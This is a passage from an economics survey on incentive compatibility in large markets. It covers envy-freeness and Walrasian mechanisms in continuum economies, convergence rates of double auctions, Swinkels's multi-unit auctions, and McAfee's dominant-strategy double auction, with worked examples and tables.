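Hammond's 1979 article, *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies*, applied the same reasoning to rules other than the Walrasian one. Suppose a rule gives every agent who reports t the same net trade f(t, ν), meaning the goods she receives minus those she hands over. Honesty is optimal if

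uₜ(f(t, ν)) ≥ uₜ(f(t′, ν)) for all t, t′ and ν,

where uₜ now measures type t's utility from a net trade. The same ν appears on both sides because, as Hammond (1998), in *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies*, explains, one individual cannot change the apparent distribution. But the inequality is also the definition of envy-freeness, applied to net trades. In a continuum, then, an anonymous rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is envy-free at every reported distribution. (The comparison has to include types that nobody else reports, since a liar might be the only one to claim such a type.)

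The Walrasian rule passes this test because all traders choose from the same set of trades, those with zero net cost at the market-clearing prices. A trader may still envy a richer neighbour's consumption, but she could not obtain it by lying about her tastes.

Nehring's *Incentive-Compatibility in Large Games* (1995) extended the result to rules that treat agents differently and to indirect mechanisms. Suppose a game is in Nash equilibrium and no player can affect anyone else's outcome. If an agent of type t preferred the outcome of type t′, she could get it by playing type t′'s strategy, and nobody else would have a reason to respond. No agent can gain by switching strategies in equilibrium, so no agent has such a preference, and the equilibrium outcomes form a strategy-proof rule. A planner who knows the exact distribution of tastes, but not who has which, gains nothing from that knowledge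 unless the mechanism can make agents check one another's reports.

Nehring also proved that with infinitely many players and independent types, a Bayesian equilibrium, in which agents know only their own types, is almost surely a Nash equilibrium as well. Ex post, interim and Bayes-Nash incentives can differ greatly in a finite market, as Watt's example showed, but the differences nearly disappear in the limit. A theorem about the continuum therefore doesn't establish which of these standards a large finite market will meet.

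### From efficiency back to competitive prices

Many envy-free rules, such as a ban on all trade, are wasteful, so Champsaur and Laroque also required efficiency. In *A Note on Incentives in Large Economies* (1982), they studied anonymous and efficient mechanisms with a continuum of traders and gave conditions under which some or all of their Nash equilibria yield competitive allocations. They paid particular attention to direct mechanisms in which truth-telling is an equilibrium. A year earlier they had proved a closely related theorem on fair allocations, which Hammond presents in simplified form in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (2004). If types vary smoothly and form a connected family, an interior allocation is efficient and envy-free only if it is Walrasian.

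1. In an efficient allocation with smooth preferences, all agents value the goods at the same relative rates. These rates define prices p at which each agent's trade is the best she could buy for what it costs.
2. The trades of type t may have a value w(t) at these prices that is not zero. A positive w(t) is a subsidy to that type, and a negative one is a tax.
3. Compare two types a small distance h apart. The poorer type could pose as the richer one. Her goods would then come in slightly the wrong proportions, which costs her an amount of order h², because small departures from an optimum do little harm. Since she doesn't envy the richer type, the difference in w cannot exceed this cost.
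4. A function that changes by at most a multiple of h² over every small distance h has a slope of zero, so w is constant.
5. The taxes and subsidies must balance, so w is zero for everybody. All agents then choose from the same budget set, which makes the allocation Walrasian.

Step 3 fails if the types are far apart. Hammond gives the example of scholars, who mainly want books, and prodigals, who mainly want conspicuous consumption. A rule can tax the scholars to subsidise the prodigals without creating envy, because a scholar doesn't want the prodigals' goods.

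The utility functions x^a·y^(1−a) illustrate how large such a tax can be. If everyone has the same endowment and the weight on x is either 0.4 or 0.6, one type can have up to about 8 per cent more to spend than the other without causing envy. Adding nine types with evenly spaced weights in between reduces the largest possible difference between the two extreme types to about 0.8 per cent, and adding ninety-nine reduces it to about 0.08 per cent.

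Side trades would also defeat the tax. A scholar could claim to be a prodigal, collect the more valuable bundle and swap the luxuries for books. Hammond shows, without assuming efficiency or a smooth family of types, that any anonymous mechanism that withstands such exchanges among finite groups must be Walrasian.

By the converse result, a designer who does not know ν, and wants efficiency and honesty at every distribution, must pick a Walrasian allocation for each one. But Mas-Colell and Vives (1993), in *Implementation in Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, point out that the equilibrium price correspondence generally has no continuous selection. As the distribution changes gradually, the equilibrium the rule has been selecting may disappear, and the price must then jump to that of another equilibrium. They cite Champsaur and Laroque for the resulting impossibility theorem. A jump does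 not harm incentives in the continuum, but in a nearby finite economy one agent may gain by triggering it, as the buyer in Watt's economy does.

### Does the limit describe any finite economy?

Aumann had defended the continuum in 1964 by comparing it to fluid mechanics, which treats water as continuous to make the mathematics easier, though water consists of finitely many molecules. The analogy is persuasive only if large finite economies behave like the limit, and they may not behave like it with respect to incentives.

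Suppose a rule uses Walrasian prices if the average reported weight on x is at most 1/2, and otherwise forbids all trade. In a continuum this rule is strategy-proof. Consider instead n owners of x and n owners of y who all have a weight of 1/2, except for one owner of x with a weight of 0.51. If everybody is honest, the average is just above 1/2, so nobody can trade and her utility is zero. If she reports 0.5, trade is allowed, and she gets half a unit of each good and a utility of 0.5, however large n is.

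Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, called the practical relevance of continuum mechanisms unsatisfactory because these mechanisms still had "no good counterparts for finite economies". They contrasted this with the core, the set of allocations that no group of traders can improve on by trading among themselves. As a finite economy grows, its core often converges to the Walrasian allocations, so a theorem about the core of a continuum economy can help describe large finite ones. By contrast, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson found in 1995 that, under further conditions such as anonymity, strategy-proof rules for finite exchange economies allow trade only in fixed proportions, which remains inefficient however many people take part.

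That theorem concerns exact strategy-proofness in finite economies. A defender of continuum models can reply that approximate honesty, or an approximately efficient equilibrium, is enough. Mas-Colell and Vives relied on approximately efficient equilibrium.

### Equilibria of large finite economies

Mas-Colell and Vives considered only mechanisms whose outcomes vary continuously with the distribution of reports, which excludes the rule that closes the market. They formed a finite economy by drawing N agents independently from ν, and each agent knows only her own type. They studied every Bayesian equilibrium of the reporting game, without assuming that agents report honestly.

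In their main approximation theorem, they show that for every ε > 0, the joint distribution of true types and reports in any sufficiently large economy lies within ε of some equilibrium of the continuum economy with probability at least 1 − ε. The law of large numbers makes the distribution of reports nearly certain in a large economy, even if individual agents randomise. Since outcomes vary continuously with this distribution, each agent faces almost the same choice as she would in the continuum. A report that is a best reply in ever larger economies must therefore be a best reply in the limit.

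The theorem does not guarantee that every equilibrium of the continuum has equilibria of finite economies near it. Mas-Colell and Vives therefore looked for mechanisms whose continuum equilibria all give agents the same utilities. The Walrasian mechanism has this property if every possible distribution of reports has a unique market-clearing price vector. In any continuum equilibrium, each agent reports so as to obtain her true demand at the going prices. Those prices therefore also clear the true economy, and by assumption only one price vector does. As a result, every Bayesian equilibrium of a sufficiently large finite economy is almost efficient with probability close to one, even if nobody reports the exact truth.

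Thomson's bad equilibria do not contradict this, because they arise only when the reported economies have many market-clearing prices in the limit. Requiring unique market-clearing prices for every possible distribution of reports rules out such economies. This is a stronger requirement than uniqueness at the true economy, because it restricts what traders may report as well as what they truly want.

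Quasilinear utility with strictly concave values satisfies it. Mas-Colell and Vives give the example of a cartel that wants to produce a given total at the lowest cost but does not know its members' costs. The cartel gives each firm an equal share of the revenue and of the production duty, then lets the firms trade duties in a Walrasian market. Suppose each firm's duty is 3 units, and producing q units costs q²/2 for half of the firms and q² for the other half. The market clears when firms pay 4 for each unit of duty they give up.

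| Firm's true cost | Production if honest | Net cost if honest | Net cost if it claims the other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| q²/2 | 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| q² | 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 16 − 4 = 12 |

Both types do best by being honest, and production is as cheap as possible because the last unit costs every firm 4.

If an economy may have several equilibria, a designer who knows ν can still solve the problem when there are only two goods. She fixes a price that clears the true economy and, if reported supply and demand differ, rations whichever is larger. Honest reporting remains optimal because each trader gets as close to her desired trade as the ration allows. Mas-Colell and Vives could not, in general, extend this to more than two goods, because a trader rationed in one market may want to lie in another.

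They also give a counterexample without continuity. The designer knows ν, assigns each report its intended trade and taxes over-reported types to cover any shortage. With a continuum of traders, this works and has no bad equilibrium. But in any finite economy, each report comes from a whole number of people, while the target distribution spreads the types smoothly over an interval. The tax formula therefore counts every report as over-represented and splits the shortage equally among all agents. This creates an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same false report and gives up a unit of one good for nothing. The loss per person doesn't shrink as the economy grows.

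Córdoba and Hammond doubt that a designer would know the distribution of private characteristics. Their objection applies to the rationing and tax schemes but not to the Walrasian mechanism, which uses only the agents' reports. Mas-Colell and Vives acknowledge that they have no rate of convergence and do not allow for shocks that affect many agents at once. *Perfect Competition in Differential Information Economies* (2006) addresses such shocks. It shows that incentive-compatible Walrasian allocations exist in a continuum economy if agents' signals are independent given the true state of the world, and it derives an approximate version for large finite economies.

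### Finitely many types

Honesty can be exactly optimal in a finite economy if agents can choose among only finitely many reports. Let V_t(p) be the highest utility that type t can reach at prices p. Suppose that at every price vector that can arise, receiving another type's demand instead of her own costs an agent at least c > 0. Suppose also that one report among n can change the utility available to her by at most δₙ, whatever the others report, and that δₙ goes to zero. If her lie changes the prices from p to p′, her utility is at most

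V_t(p′) − c ≤ V_t(p) + δₙ − c.

An honest report gives her V_t(p). The loss from imitating another type stays fixed while the benefit from moving the price vanishes, so once δₙ is smaller than c, every lie makes her worse off.

In the cartel example, honesty is a dominant strategy even with two firms if q²/2 and q² are the only costs they may report. The replicated two-trader economy shows how the required size depends on the distance between types. If everybody else honestly reports a weight of 1/2, it pays Trader A to report a higher weight a exactly when

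n < 1/(2a − 1).

Reporting 0.9 benefits the trader only when n = 1, reporting 0.6 only when n is at most 4, and reporting 0.51 only when n is at most 49. If she can report any weight, then for every n there is some false report that benefits her.

The first of the argument's two conditions is that c must be positive, which requires each type to strictly prefer her own trade to every other type's. Mas-Colell and Vives call such an allocation strictly self-selective, and state that Walrasian allocations have this property because preferences are strictly convex. Strict convexity makes each type's demand unique, but it does not ensure that different types have different demands. Suppose two types demand the same bundle at a price of 1 and different bundles at all other prices. Other traders' reports may put the price so close to 1 that either type would lose almost no utility by imitating the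 other, and a small gain from lying can then remain in very large economies.

Second, δₙ must go to zero for all possible reports by the others. Under standard assumptions, it does if every distribution of the finitely many types has a unique market-clearing price vector. If prices vary continuously only near the true distribution, the argument shows that honesty is optimal when the others are honest, but not that it is a dominant strategy.

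According to Watt, Jackson's *Incentive compatibility and competitive allocations* (1992) showed that the best report converges to the truth as the economy grows. Jackson and Kremer (2003), in *Envy-Freeness and Implementation in Large Economies*, credit the same article, along with one by Faruk Gul and Andrew Postlewaite from that year, with showing that the Walrasian mechanism is exactly dominant-strategy incentive compatible in large economies with finitely many types. The two descriptions are compatible because, when the possible types are a fixed distance apart, a best report that converges to the truth must eventually equal it. With a continuum of types, the best report can converge to the truth and still be slightly false in economies of every size.

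Small misreports affect prices more when many traders make them. With a hundred owners of each good, one owner of x who reports 0.503 instead of 0.5 raises the price by about 0.006 per cent. If all hundred do so, it rises by about 0.6 per cent. Having many traders does not by itself average out these distortions, because all the owners of x exaggerate in the same direction. Jackson and Manelli's 1997 theorem covers this case under its restrictions on what traders find plausible. It does not require the traders to be in equilibrium, and its conclusion applies to allocations as well as prices.

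### Envy-freeness as a limit on all mechanisms

Jackson and Kremer turned Hammond's observation into a theorem about finite economies. They asked which allocation rules a sequence of mechanisms can approximate as the population grows, if honesty must be exactly optimal in expectation at every population size. Each agent has a publicly known label, such as "buyer" or "seller", and one of finitely many private types, which depend on a common state of the world. Honesty must remain optimal even if an agent learns the state, which excludes mechanisms that extract private information by exploiting small differences in agents' beliefs.

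They proved that the limiting rule must be envy-free among agents with the same label. In a large economy, an agent who claims to be of type t′ receives almost exactly what real agents of type t′ receive, so she would misreport her type if she envied them.

This gives another explanation for Roberts's negative result on public goods. If everyone benefits from a project and people differ only in their private value for it, an envy-free rule must charge them all the same. Jackson and Kremer conclude that if no one may be left worse off, the project never goes ahead in the limit.

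For private goods, and for public goods from which a mechanism can exclude people, envy-freeness is also sufficient if agents' preferences do not depend on the state. The mechanism picks about √n agents at random (about 100 out of 10,000) and gives them a fixed allocation that ignores their reports. It then estimates the state from those reports and applies the envy-free rule to everyone else. The sampled agents have no reason to lie, and the others cannot affect the estimate. According to the 2003 draft, the difficult part of such a scheme is achieving feasibility and budget balance.

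Jackson and Kremer mention this kind of indirect mechanism partly because the direct Walrasian mechanism "turns out to have problems" when there are infinitely many types, unless one restricts agents' beliefs. They credit the point to Thomson, to Yoshihiko Otani and Joseph Sicilian, and to Jackson and Manelli. The remark is in a footnote to the 2003 draft but not in the 2005 revision.

The revision adds an example in which envy-freeness is not enough. Jackson and Kremer consider a rule that builds a public project when most people oppose it and rejects it when most people want it. Nobody envies anyone, since the decision is the same for everyone, but each person would like to report the opposite of her true preference. No mechanism that makes honesty exactly optimal can approximate this rule. In a large population, though, a person's gain from lying is tiny because her report rarely changes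 the decision. The rule therefore meets an approximate interim standard, and Azevedo and Budish later proved that envy-freeness is sufficient for that standard.

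## Double auctions and the speed of convergence, 1989–2006

Neither Roberts and Postlewaite nor Mas-Colell and Vives showed how many traders a market needs for the gain from lying to be small. The gain may go to zero as the market grows and still be substantial with ten thousand traders. To find how fast it shrinks, theorists turned from the general exchange economy to a market simple enough that they could write down each trader's problem.

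### A market in which everybody trades one unit

In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit offers at the same time. Suppose m sellers each own one unit of a good and m buyers each want one. A buyer's value is the most she would pay, a seller's value is the least he would accept, and all values lie between 0 and 1. Utility is quasilinear, so a buyer with value v who pays p gains v − p.

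Arrange the 2m bids and offers in increasing order, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s₂ₘ. There are m units for the m traders with the highest reports, so any price between sₘ and sₘ₊₁ clears the market. The k-double auction picks the price

(1 − k)·sₘ + k·sₘ₊₁,

where k is a fixed number from 0 to 1. It is a Walrasian mechanism with an explicit rule for choosing among the market-clearing prices.

For example, suppose three buyers have values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three sellers have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If everyone bids honestly, any price between 0.5 and 0.6 clears the market and two units are traded. With k = 1 the price is 0.6, which is the second buyer's own bid, so she gains nothing from her purchase. She could have bid 0.52 and bought the unit at that price. But if she bids 0.45, the price becomes 0.5, she and the seller with a value of 0.5 don't trade, and the 0.1 they would have gained between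 them is lost.

Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) analysed the case k = 1 in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*. A seller then sells only if his offer is below sₘ₊₁, so his offer never sets the price he receives, and honesty is a dominant strategy for him. Only buyers have a reason to misreport, which they do by bidding less than their values (shading).

### What a buyer risks by shading her bid

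Consider a buyer with value v who bids b. Let x and y be the m-th and (m + 1)-th lowest of the other 2m − 1 reports. There are three possible outcomes:

- If b is below x, she buys nothing.
- If b is between x and y, she buys at her own bid.
- If b is above y, she buys at y, and her bid has no effect on the price.

Now suppose she raises her bid by a small amount Δ. With probability g(b)Δ, where g is the density of x, she overtakes x and wins a unit worth v − b to her that she would otherwise have missed. With probability M(b), the chance that x < b < y, she was already setting the price and now pays Δ more. At her best bid these two effects balance:

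(v − b)·g(b) = M(b).

She therefore shades by M(b)/g(b). This ratio is easy to compute if she expects everyone else to be honest and all values are independent draws from one distribution F with density f. Writing C for (2m − 1)!/(m!(m − 1)!), we have

M(b) = C·F(b)^m·(1 − F(b))^(m−1),

g(b) = m·C·f(b)·F(b)^(m−1)·(1 − F(b))^(m−1).

Almost everything cancels, which leaves

v − b = F(b)/(m·f(b)).

With values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, this gives b = mv/(m + 1). A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.4 if there are two traders on each side, about 0.55 if there are ten and 0.594 if there are a hundred.

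The factor 1/m comes from two changes. A bid of 0.5 has about an 18 per cent chance of setting the price with ten traders on each side and a 5.6 per cent chance with a hundred, so the chance falls roughly as 1/√m. The position of x also becomes more predictable, and its density near 0.5 rises roughly as √m. Shading therefore helps her less often, and a given amount of shading is more likely to make her miss a good trade.

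As m grows, a buyer's gain from shading her bid falls faster than the amount she shades. If her value is 0.5 and the other traders are honest, bidding optimally instead of honestly raises her expected utility by about 0.004 when m = 10 and by about 0.00014 when m = 100.

### When the other buyers shade too

In equilibrium the other buyers are not honest, and their bidding function B is unknown, so one cannot simply compute g. Satterthwaite and Williams dealt with this by leaving the rival buyers out of g. Bids rise with values in any equilibrium, so the possibility of overtaking a rival buyer can only add to the reward for bidding higher. Without it, there remains the possibility of overtaking a seller, and sellers are honest. If f₁ is the density of sellers' values, the buyer's best bid must satisfy

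m·f₁(b)·K·(v − b) ≤ M,

where K is the probability that an offer just above b is the one she needs to beat. K and M are nearly the same probability, since they differ only in whether one particular seller is in the sample. The ratio M/K therefore stays bounded as m grows, and

v − B(v) ≤ κ(v)/m.

The constant κ(v) depends on the two distributions of values but not on m, and the bound holds in every equilibrium in which sellers are honest and buyers share a bidding function. In the uniform case, b = mv/(m + 1) is an equilibrium, so no faster rate can hold for all equilibria. The bound is loose, since it allows a buyer with a value of 0.5 to shade her bid by 1.5/m, about three times as much as she does in this equilibrium. Williams extended the result to unequal numbers of buyers and sellers, with the smaller number in place of m, so adding buyers beyond the number of sellers does not improve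 the bound.

When k lies strictly between 0 and 1, a buyer who determines sₘ₊₁ moves the price by only k times the change in her bid. If everyone else is honest, she shades her bid by k·F/(m·f), and by a symmetric argument a seller exaggerates by (1 − k)(1 − F)/(m·f). Changing k shifts the incentive to lie from one side to the other without removing it. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, proved that misreports in this more general auction are also of order 1/m and that the resulting inefficiency is of order 1/m².

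Their theorem describes what symmetric equilibria must look like if they exist. Fudenberg, Mobius and Szeidl (2004), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Large Double Auctions*, showed that one does exist in sufficiently large markets. In a market with N traders, its bids are within order 1/N of the traders' true values. They also allowed values to share a common random component. A buyer with a high value can then expect high bids from others, which could lead her to bid less than a buyer with a lower value. But this information affects her bid only through her estimate of how likely she is to set the price. Since she barely shades her bid in a large market, the effect is too small to reverse the order of the bids.

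### How much trade is lost

The inefficiency shrinks faster than the misreports because a small misreport can only prevent trades that were worth little. Suppose a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c fail to trade although v > c. Her bid b was at most the price and his offer c was at least the price, so b ≤ c, and the lost gain v − c is no greater than her shading v − b. That shading is of order 1/m, so each missed trade loses at most an amount of that order. The number of missed trades doesn't grow with the market, since on average only a bounded number of traders have values within 1/m of the price. The total loss is therefore of order 1/m, while the possible gains from trade grow in proportion to m, so the loss as a share of those gains is of order 1/m².

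Satterthwaite and Williams computed the expected losses for uniform values, using the equilibrium b = mv/(m + 1):

| Traders on each side | Bid as a share of value | Gains lost in the buyer's bid double auction | Gains lost in the best possible mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 86% | 0.75% | 0.69% |
| 8 | 89% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.26% | 0.25% |
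| 12 | 92% | 0.18% | 0.17% |

With twelve traders on each side, buyers still understate their values by about 8 per cent, yet the market loses less than 0.2 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Peter Cramton had objected in 1984 that a one-shot auction assumes traders will not reopen the market, even when they can see from the bids that profitable trades remain. Satterthwaite and Williams replied that in a large market the unrealized gains are too small for this to matter much.

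The last column is a benchmark, because some loss is unavoidable. Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller with independent private values cannot always trade efficiently without an outside subsidy, unless it is clear in advance whether they should trade (recounted in McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, 2007). The best possible mechanism maximises expected gains subject to this kind of constraint. Gresik and Satterthwaite showed in *Rate of Convergence to Efficiency* (1989) that its relative loss is at most of order (ln T)/T², where T measures the number of traders.

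A designer would have to know the distributions of values to run that mechanism, whereas the rules of the double auction don't depend on them. The double auction loses very little efficiency in exchange. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams compared mechanisms by how fast their inefficiency vanishes under the least favourable distributions. They proved that among mechanisms that are incentive compatible, give each trader a reason to take part and balance the budget in expectation, none has a faster worst-case rate than the k-double auction.

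### What the assumptions contribute

These results assume independent private values, or at least values that are independent given a common component. They also require a density that stays away from zero, because a buyer shades her bid by about F/(m·f), which grows as the density f falls. When few others have values near the price, she can lower her bid a long way with little risk that someone will outbid her. If half of all values lie below the likely price, she shades by about 0.5/m when the density there is 1 and by about 10/m when it is 0.05, so it takes twenty times as many traders to keep her bid equally close to her true value.

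In Watt's economy, the extreme case, all the other buyers value the good at 1, so the density is zero over the whole range through which the remaining buyer lowers her report. She runs no risk, and adding more buyers with a value of 1 doesn't change that. The density condition serves the same purpose as continuity of the equilibrium price correspondence in Roberts and Postlewaite. It also determines the constant in the rate, so a designer who knows only that misreports are of order 1/m can't tell whether twenty traders are enough or four hundred are needed.

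### Swinkels's bidders who stay pivotal

A trader who wants several units has a further reason to misreport, because a lower price on one unit also saves her money on the others. In *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions*, Swinkels (2001) studied auctions of many identical units to such bidders, whose values may come from different distributions. The equilibria are generally inefficient, but Swinkels proved that they approach full efficiency as the auctions grow, provided there is enough uncertainty about total demand or supply.

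*The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2015) retells an example due to Swinkels that shows why the uncertainty is needed. An auctioneer sells N units to N bidders, each of whom wants up to two. Each bidder has two values drawn uniformly between 2 and 3, the larger for her first unit and the smaller for her second. The N highest bids win, and winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit.

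In one equilibrium, everybody bids honestly for a first unit and zero for a second. Each bidder wins one unit and the price is zero. To win a second unit, a bidder would have to outbid somebody else's first bid, which is at least 2. That bid would then become the highest losing bid, so she would pay at least 4 for two units instead of nothing for one. The second unit is worth at most 3 to her, so winning it would make her worse off, however large N is.

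| Average per unit sold | Equilibrium with zero second bids | Honest bids, large N |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | 2.67 | 2.75 |
| Price | 0 | about 2.5 |
| Bidders' gain | 2.67 | about 0.25 |

The efficiency loss is only 3 per cent, but it never shrinks, and the seller loses all the revenue. As with Thomson's bad equilibria, honest reporting would be nearly optimal if everyone else reported honestly, because one bidder then hardly moves the price. But in the equilibrium with zero second bids, a bidder who reported both her values honestly would lose at least 1.

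Every bidder stays pivotal because the number of serious bids equals the number of units, and everybody knows it. Demand equals supply at every price between 0 and 2, so one more serious bid makes the price jump. Suppose each bidder independently fails to arrive with a probability of 5 per cent. Among 10,000 bidders, the number who arrive has a standard deviation of about 22, and no particular number has a probability above 2 per cent. Units will usually be left over, so a bidder can win a second unit at a low price with a modest bid, and the original bids are no longer an equilibrium.

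Swinkels's own condition, as Feldman and colleagues describe it, is that the probability of any exact number of units being for sale must go to zero as the market grows. According to *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015), the result for single-price auctions covers any mix of the lowest winning bid and the highest losing bid as the price. Feldman and colleagues found that the kind of uncertainty needed for efficiency depends on the market. When an auctioneer sells different goods in simultaneous auctions, random supply can leave a lasting inefficiency because bidders do not know which goods to pursue, whereas random attendance by bidders removes it.

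Making an auction larger does not by itself limit the market power of a bidder whose demand grows with it. Baisa and Burkett note in *Large Auctions with a Large Bidder* that Swinkels assumes every bidder demands a negligible share of the units for sale. The theorem therefore does not cover a dealer who wants a tenth of a treasury bill issue, just as Roberts and Postlewaite's results do not cover a cartel with a fixed share of the traders.

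### Several units, dependent values

Cripps and Swinkels (2006), in *Efficiency of large double auctions*, allowed for these complications in two-sided markets. Traders may own or want several units, their private values need not be symmetric or independent, and the number of participants may be random. The main condition is "a little independence". Without some such condition, values could be perfectly dependent, and a trader could infer from her own value exactly what everyone else would bid. She could then know that she was pivotal, like the bidders in Swinkels's example.

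Under this condition, all nontrivial equilibria become efficient as the market grows. "Nontrivial" excludes outcomes such as one in which every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks for 1, so that nobody can gain by deviating alone. For any α > 0, however small, inefficiency disappears at the rate 1/n^(2−α). This is almost the same rate as in the market with one unit per trader, although the model is far more general.

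This theorem depends on private values. If a good's worth to one trader depends on what others know, as with shares or oil fields, that trader's bid also has to take into account what the price will reveal. Reny and Perry (2006) showed that a large double auction of this kind generically has an almost efficient equilibrium if bids are restricted to a sufficiently fine grid of prices. They proved only that such an equilibrium exists, whereas Cripps and Swinkels's theorem covers all nontrivial equilibria. In *Price Discovery*, Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2018) combined theorems with numerical examples in a computable model that covers both correlated private values and values that depend on what others know.

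### What an honest trader can rely on

These theorems concern Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which traders misreport slightly. In the uniform market with twelve traders on each side, a buyer with a value of 0.6 should bid 0.554. To work this out, she needs to know the distribution of values, the number of traders and the others' strategy. A designer can tell her that honesty will reduce her profit only slightly on average if the others behave as predicted, but can't tell her that it is her best choice.

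The result also allows large gains from lying at some sets of reports. In the earlier market where every buyer values the good at 1 and every seller at 0, one buyer can gain almost 1 by lying if k = 1, whatever m is. The theorems concern expected gains, which such unlikely profiles hardly affect.

A designer can ensure that no trader gains by lying by fixing the price in advance and choosing traders at random from whichever side is too numerous. This loses some of the possible gains from trade, because a buyer who would gain a lot is as likely to be left out as one who would gain a little. With uniform values and a price of 0.5, Satterthwaite and Williams report a loss of 22 per cent of the possible gains with two traders on each side and 13 per cent with twelve. The corresponding losses in the double auction are 7.4 and 0.18 per cent. For a single buyer and a single seller, McAfee proved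 that if the buyer's median value is higher than the seller's median cost, any fixed price between the two secures at least half of the possible gains.

The working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* compares how quickly the relative loss shrinks under three mechanisms. With a fixed price, the loss is of order 1/√m, because the numbers of willing buyers and willing sellers typically differ by order √m, while the gains from trade grow in proportion to m. In the double auction, the loss is of order 1/m². A mechanism with separate prices for buyers and sellers, in which honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone, has a loss of order 1/m. It uses the idea behind the double auction that McAfee published in 1992.

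## Mechanisms built to be strategy-proof and nearly Walrasian, 1992–2013

In the double auctions of the previous section, traders misreport slightly, which makes the market only slightly less efficient. A designer can instead require exact or almost exact honesty, and how close a mechanism can then come to the Walrasian outcome depends heavily on the market. When everybody trades a single unit, this requirement sacrifices very little of the gains from trade. In a general exchange economy, it can leave gains unrealised however many people take part, unless the designer relaxes other conditions that look harmless.

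### McAfee's double auction

In *A dominant strategy double auction*, McAfee (1992) designed a mechanism that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy for both buyers and sellers. It does this by ensuring that nobody who trades sets the price at which she trades. The mechanism ranks buyers by reported value from highest to lowest, b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ …, and sellers by reported cost from lowest to highest, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ …. If k is the largest number for which bₖ ≥ sₖ, efficiency requires k trades.

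1. It computes a candidate price p = (bₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₁)/2 from the reports of the next pair, who should not trade.
2. If p lies between sₖ and bₖ, the first k buyers and the first k sellers trade at p.
3. If it does not, the k-th pair drops out. The other k − 1 buyers pay bₖ each, and the other k − 1 sellers receive sₖ each.

Suppose three buyers value a unit at 9, 8 and 3, and three sellers have costs of 2, 7 and 8. Two trades are efficient and would yield a total gain of (9 − 2) + (8 − 7) = 8. The candidate price is the average of the third buyer's value and the third seller's cost, which is 5.5. The second seller would not sell at that price, so the second pair drops out. The first buyer pays 8 and the first seller receives 7. Their trade yields a gain of 7, of which the buyer gets 1, the seller 5 and the market organiser 1. If the third seller's cost were 12, the candidate price would be 7.5,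 and both pairs would trade at it.

Nobody can gain by lying in this example. The second seller could bring his pair back into the market by reporting a cost of 5, but he would then sell a unit that costs him 7 for 5.5. The second buyer could displace the first by reporting 10, but she would pay 9. The first buyer pays 8 if she reports anything above 8, and doesn't buy if she reports less.

The mechanism loses at most one trade, the least valuable one. With k efficient trades, the loss is therefore at most 1/k of the possible gains, or 1 per cent if k is 100. This bound holds for every set of values, so it doesn't require the assumptions about densities used in the results on ordinary double auctions. In 2007 McAfee called the 1992 argument the easiest proof that the loss per trader goes to zero in inverse proportion to the size of the smaller side of the market.

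The bound counts the organiser's revenue as a gain, but the traders may not. Suppose a hundred buyers value a unit at 9 and one values it at 1, while a hundred sellers have a cost of 4 and one has a cost of 5. The candidate price is 3, which is too low for the sellers, so 99 pairs trade, with buyers paying 9 and sellers receiving 4. The organiser collects 495 of the possible 500, and the traders gain nothing. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, point out that the organiser's revenue can account for almost all the gain from trade, and they propose a double auction in which payments balance exactly. The problem is much smaller if values are spread smoothly, because with m traders on each side the gap between the two prices is then of order 1/m, and so is the organiser's share of the gains.

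In McAfee's auction, each buyer wants one unit and each seller owns one. Loertscher and Mezzetti's *A dominant strategy double clock auction with estimation-based tâtonnement* (2021) allows traders to buy or sell several units of one good. Sincere bidding is a dominant strategy equilibrium in their auction, and the organiser never runs a deficit. The auction becomes efficient in large markets if values are only weakly dependent and satisfy an identifiability condition.

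### Barberà and Jackson's fixed proportions

A general exchange economy is harder, because agents choose quantities of several goods and no organiser stands by to absorb what is left over. Barberà and Jackson (1995), in *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, characterised the strategy-proof rules for such economies. Agents may have any continuous, increasing and strictly quasi-concave utility function, which means roughly that they prefer mixtures of goods to extremes. Besides strategy-proofness, the theorem imposes these conditions:

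- Resource balance: the agents together end up with exactly the goods they brought.
- Individual rationality: this is another name for the participation constraint in Hurwicz's theorem.
- Anonymity: only the agents' characteristics matter, not their names.
- Non-bossiness: an agent cannot change what somebody else gets without changing what she gets herself.

Tierney (2021), in *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, also lists tie-freeness, a technical condition under which, when preferences are convex, an agent is indifferent between two reports only if she receives the same bundle from both.

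Under these conditions, agents can trade only in a finite number of proportions that the designer fixes in advance. With two goods, x and y, and n agents, the designer lists at most n − 1 prices of x in terms of y, in increasing order. The rule uses the k-th price if, at that price, exactly k agents want to hold at least as much x as they own. All trade takes place at this price. If buyers want more than sellers offer, or the reverse, the rule rations the side that wants to trade more, so that every constrained agent on that side trades the same amount.

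An example shows why such a rule stays inefficient as the economy grows. A thousand people each own one unit of x and one unit of y, and their utility is x^a·y^(1−a). Half of them have a = 0.2 and the other half have a = 0.8. The Walrasian price of x is 1, at which each person in the first half sells 0.6 units of x to someone in the second half. Suppose the designer has put this price 500th on the list. Five hundred people want to buy at it, so the rule selects it, and the outcome is efficient.

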